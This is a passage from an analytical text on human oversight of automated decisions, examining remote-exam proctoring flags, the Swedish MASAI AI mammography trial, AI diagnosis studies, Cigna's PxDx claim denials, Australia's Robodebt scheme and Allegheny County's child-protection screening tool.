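Many flags got no review. In May 2021, the exam supervision company ProctorU announced that it would stop selling fully automated supervision. According to the company, schools and testing bodies had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. An audit at the University of Iowa found that only 14% of faculty members reviewed the results from their supervision software.

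If the university in the example reviewed 11% of its 117 flags at random, it would look at 13 recordings, about two of which would show a student who cheated. Ignoring the other flags would make the software almost useless for catching cheating, and acting on them without review would punish mostly honest students.

Unflagged recordings need checks too. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente, Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students take an exam under Proctorio, another supervision program, and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of them, and a human reviewer caught one. The trial was small, but software that caught half of cheaters would miss all six only 1.6% of the time.

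Reviewing every case is not enough if the reviewers misunderstand the evidence. In 2021, Dartmouth's medical school charged 17 students with looking up course material during remote exams, based on activity records from Canvas, its online course system, rather than on webcam flags. The students' devices could have produced such records automatically while a course page was open in the background. Some students told The New York Times that they had less than 48 hours to respond to the charges and two minutes to speak at a hearing. The school dropped seven cases early on. It imposed penalties as severe as expulsion in the other ten, but dropped those cases in June and apologised.

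### A wrong hint and a wrong accusation

A wrong hint in a maths lesson usually delays a student by a few minutes, and the teacher and the software can detect the misunderstanding in the next exercise. Supervised automation is therefore reasonable in the classroom, provided that someone looks for students who remain confused without triggering an alert. A wrong accusation of cheating in a remote exam can make a student fail a course or lose a career. A flag should therefore only send the recording to a person for review, and the student's mark should stand until that person decides.

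A teacher also has to respond within the lesson, while an exam office can spend several days reviewing a recording before it accuses anyone. It should use those days to consult someone who understands the software and to let the student see the evidence and reply. Once the office has announced a penalty, correcting a mistake may take months, during which the student may miss a term or a job.

Classroom teachers usually know the student, so they can tell whether silence means concentration or confusion, while an exam reviewer may have only the recording to go on. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a 17-year-old at a Florida college whom the supervision program Honorlock had flagged. A professor who had never met the student watched the video and took the student's habit of looking down before answering as a sign of cheating. The student, who said looking down was a way of thinking, received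 a zero.

Familiarity can also mislead, since a teacher who expects little of a student may treat a good result as suspicious. The reviewer should first judge a mix of flagged and unflagged recordings without knowing which were flagged or what the students' past marks were. If a recording still looks suspicious, the student should explain what happened. A teacher who knows the student can confirm facts such as a disability or a habit of reading questions aloud, but should not decide the case alone.

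## Health care and public benefits

A missed tumour or a false debt can do lasting damage before anyone discovers it, whereas an exam board can correct most wrong marks within a few months. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies handle more cases than their staff can study closely, so they have strong reason to automate. The four examples below come from cancer screening, health insurance, welfare debts and child protection.

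### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammography. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which images need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

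This is task sharing because a radiologist read every examination and the software could neither clear a woman nor call her back for more tests. Its only independent decision was whether a second radiologist would also read the examination.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
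| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not called back. The detection figures come from Sánchez's (2026) review of the trial's three analyses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which also reports that AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from 200,000 to about 112,000 per 100,000 women.

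The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the results met that standard. The data are compatible with a rate between 35% lower and 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

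The gain in detection is much clearer, although its value to patients is uncertain. Per 100,000 women, reading with AI found about 140 more cancers, but only about 21 fewer appeared between screenings. Because random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers to begin with, many of the remaining 120 or so would probably have come to light later without AI. Finding those early may save lives, but others might never have caused any harm, and detecting them is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

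In the radiology experiment described earlier, an AI's probabilities did not make radiologists more accurate on average. MASAI's software put a mark on the image, which is easier to use than a probability because radiologists can check it by looking. It also directed the second reading to the examinations most likely to show cancer. The trial tested both features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

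A hospital that copies the arrangement may get different results with a different version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a model on past examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% and 6.5%, respectively, would have had only one reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are the hardest to find, so a second reader would not have seen most of them.

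A hospital could watch for this by sending a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist. If 90,000 of 100,000 examinations score 9 or less, checking 5% of them takes 4,500 readings, about a twentieth of the work the software saves. The sample would also show whether radiologists have become less careful with low scores. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. One colonoscopy study found that after AI became routine, doctors working without it detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before, but the study had no comparison group.

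### Diagnosis by AI alone

MASAI kept a radiologist in every case. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, software examined 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, and no specialist checked the result. It detected 87.2% of the people with damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the damage. The software would find 174 of them, miss 26 and wrongly refer 74 healthy people to an eye doctor. The doctor would soon correct the wrong referrals, but the 26 missed patients would go home believing their eyes are fine and would depend on regular repeat screening to catch the damage.

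That software answers one question about one kind of image. Diagnosing a patient is a much broader task, and recent models are very good at it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in April 2026. Researchers tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on real cases from a Boston emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points, from first assessment to admission. The model matched or outperformed the doctors. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the model was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models may do better. The same synopsis recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

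In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose the next question or test and revise their diagnosis as results come in. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were correct 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

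In the preprint that Microsoft released in 2025, the system scored 85.5% and physicians 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had not been allowed to use textbooks and other normal resources. The later study's figures with and without references partly address this criticism. Access to references raised physicians' scores by 14 percentage points, so the restriction did matter, but a gap of 47 points remained. Microsoft still compared its system only with individual physicians, while a hospital would give a baffling case to a team of specialists.

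Simulated cases leave out several things a hospital needs to know before it lets AI diagnose alone. In the benchmark, the answers come from a written case, and a language model invents a plausible result for any test missing from the original report. A real patient may forget a medicine, hide how much they drink or describe a pain in a way that fits three diseases. The journal's cases also all have an established diagnosis and were chosen for their difficulty, so they cannot show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The emergency cases are more ordinary but also simulated.

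A correct diagnosis also helps only if it leads to better treatment, and the simulation ended at the diagnosis. If a doctor makes the final decision, the outcome depends heavily on how the doctor uses the AI's answer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A review step could therefore lose most of the AI's advantage. By the error formula given earlier, if the AI is wrong in 17% of cases and the doctor catches 30% of those errors, review lowers the error rate only if the doctor wrongly overrides fewer than about 6% of the correct diagnoses.

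Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The comparison should show how often each is right where the other is wrong, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use the AI, the doctor or both.

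### Insurance claims denied in 1.2 seconds

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for a test or treatment that it considers medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on those grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, called PxDx, compared the procedure on the claim with the diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the system sent the claim to a doctor to sign the denial.

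Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of those 60,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 doctors.

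Each doctor was a gate under the causal test, because no denial went out without a doctor's signature. But a doctor who has not opened the file has no information about the patient that the software lacks, so the signature added a medical qualification to the decision but no medical judgement.

Patients sued Cigna in California. According to The Hospitalist, the company replied that it uses the technology, PxDx, to verify the coding of claims. Cigna also said that PxDx covers common, low-cost procedures, speeds up payments to doctors, and does not deny anyone care because it applies only after treatment.

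This partly justifies the software. Fixed rules are good at checking codes against a list, and a wrong bill for a blood test is less serious than a cancelled operation, although a patient who cannot pay the bill may avoid the next test. But it does little to justify the doctor's signature. If the check is purely clerical, Cigna doesn't need a doctor to approve the result, and if it calls for medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too short.

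Patients can appeal, but few do. According to PBS, which cited federal data, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 600 appeals. If 2% of the denials were wrong, 6,000 patients would have a good case. Even if all 600 appeals came from those patients and succeeded, 5,400 wrong denials would stand.

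California responded to insurers' growing use of algorithms with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to do so. That rule alone would have had little effect on Cigna's system, because a physician had signed every denial. But SB 1120 also requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which the reviewer cannot do without opening the patient's file.

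The law sets no minimum review time, so regulators have to establish from an insurer's records whether its reviewers did the work. It also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely shields self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

SB 1120 restricts denials but lets software approve claims by itself, so insurers can automate approvals and reserve their doctors' time for claims that may be denied. If software approves 900 of 1,000 claims and doctors spend five minutes on each of the other 100, the review takes about eight hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The insurer pays for wrong approvals, so it has a strong reason to look for them itself.

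### Robodebt in Australia

Australians who receive income support have to report their earnings every fortnight, because their payments depend on how much they earn. The tax office has yearly figures from employers. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began comparing the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The programme became known as Robodebt.

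A difference between the figures can be a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the person owes a debt. The department often treated the difference as a debt by using income averaging, which divides a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. From January to June, the student has no earnings and receives a benefit for 13 fortnights. The yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the student appears to have received A$400 too much in each of the 13 benefit fortnights:

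13 × (A$1,000 − A$200) × 0.5 = A$5,200

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works only for people whose income hardly changes during the year, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the official inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

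Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such differences and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016, the department moved the work to an online system that sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. Recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not, the system could average their income and raise a debt.

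Under Robodebt, the department therefore relied on the people it was pursuing to intervene in the automated process, and anyone who did nothing owed the money by default. These people had the strongest reason to intervene, but many lacked the documents, did not understand the letter, or never received it because they had moved.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its report calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

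When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully raised debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs. BTW Media cautions against adding these sums as damages, because people had never owed most of the money. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

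Many people challenged their debts and won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. The tribunal's first tier made these decisions and did not publish them, and the department did not appeal to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public. Each successful appeal therefore helped one person but left the rule in place for everyone else. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on the basis of averaging alone.

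Putting an officer back into the process would not have been enough to fix it. In the scheme's first year, before the online system, staff did the averaging by hand, and the debts were just as unfounded. The process used before the scheme had worked better because officers tried to find out how much the person had earned each fortnight.

The department could have used the software to choose cases and had officers work out any debts from payslips. Suppose the comparison finds 100,000 differences, and an officer needs 90 minutes at A$60 an hour to check one. Checking them all costs A$9 million. If half involve real debts averaging A$1,500, the department recovers up to A$75 million and sends no demands to the other 50,000 people. If it has too few officers, it can start with the largest differences and drop those too small to justify the cost of a check.

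### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether the county should investigate each report. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each case from 1 to 20. One of the tool's models estimates the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the child. The tool shows the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case.

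The worker decides in every case, so this is task sharing. But if any child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The worker can close a low-scoring case without that approval, so if the tool underestimates a danger, the worker has to notice it alone.

Taking the highest score among the children in a case can also expose a family to extra scrutiny partly because of its size. The scores divide past records into twenty equal groups, so about 15% of children would score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a case with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching the threshold. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real effect is smaller.

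After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

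The workers could spot a bad score using two sources of information. One was the call itself, which the models did not use. A caller might say that a violent partner moved out last week or that a child has not eaten since yesterday. The other was the family's records, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. A worker who saw several earlier reports on the screen had reason to doubt a score calculated as if the family were unknown. The county had also presented the score as one consideration among several, mainly for calls that left the worker unsure, so disagreeing with it was a normal part of the job.

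This evidence from real decisions is encouraging, but most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is a weaker guide to how workers would cope with a serious fault. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate of the risk, so a worker who departed from a wrong score did not necessarily make the right decision about the child.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for factors the algorithm could not account for.

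De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly reduce or worsen racial disparities. This is compatible with the later study's result, because they compared decisions before and after the launch, while the later study compared the workers with the algorithm alone. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were better, and Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported less clear results for the accuracy of predictions.

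The workers could not resolve every concern about the tool. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether it discriminated against families with disabilities. The models' inputs include records of behavioural health treatment. A worker can disregard a score in an individual case, but only the county can decide whether a parent's use of mental health services should count toward the score.

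### Comparing the four cases

Of the considerations listed earlier for choosing an arrangement, these cases differ most in the following:

| | MASAI | Cigna | Robodebt | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | One or two radiologists read every examination | A doctor signs every denial | The recipient has to disprove the debt | A call worker decides every case |
| Stakes | Early treatment for cancer | Usually a modest medical bill | A debt, often of thousands of dollars, for people with little money | A child's safety, or a needless investigation |
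| Volume | About 53,000 women in the AI group | Over 300,000 denials in two months | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | The calls to one county's hotline |
| Information the software lacked | Little, apart from the radiologist's own reading of the image | The patient's file, which the doctor did not open | Fortnightly earnings, which the department no longer sought | What the caller said |
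| Means of appeal | None for a missed cancer | An appeal to the insurer, which few patients use | A tribunal, whose decisions did not change the rule | None for a child whose call the county dismisses |

MASAI, Cigna and Allegheny County all required a person's approval before a decision took effect, but not all had good results. The radiologists in MASAI and the call workers in Allegheny County examined each case, while Cigna's doctors saw nothing that could have changed their minds. Four cases chosen because they are well documented cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest checking what a reviewer looks at before counting the reviewer as a safeguard.

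Private information explains much, but not all, of the difference. In Allegheny County, the person who decided had also heard the caller. In Robodebt, the department stopped collecting the decisive facts, which recipients and their employers had. The radiologists in MASAI had little information that the software lacked, but were still useful because they could interpret the same image themselves.

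Cigna and the Australian government could have approved or dropped the cases they had no time to examine, so high volume did not force them to issue so many unfavourable decisions. They benefited from the savings of not examining these cases, while patients and benefit recipients were harmed by the mistakes. When an organisation gains from one kind of error, someone outside the team that benefits should decide how much checking that kind of decision needs.

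Small losses to individual patients also add up. If 2% of 300,000 denials over two months were wrong and each cost the patient US$200, patients would lose US$1.2 million, even though a bill of a few hundred dollars seems minor, which was part of Cigna's defence.

Appeals are least effective against the most harmful errors. A woman with an undetected tumour does not know that she has anything to contest, and a young child cannot challenge a call worker's decision. Screening programmes and child-protection agencies therefore have to look for their own mistakes, for example by linking their decisions to later cancer diagnoses or hospital admissions. Researchers in Sweden could count interval cancers because they followed every woman in their study for two years.

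Organisations should use appeal results to correct the rule as well as the individual case. A benefits agency could make it policy to suspend a rule after three successful appeals on the same ground and have a lawyer from outside the programme review it. If the lawyer finds the rule unlawful, the agency should reopen every decision based on it, including those that nobody appealed.
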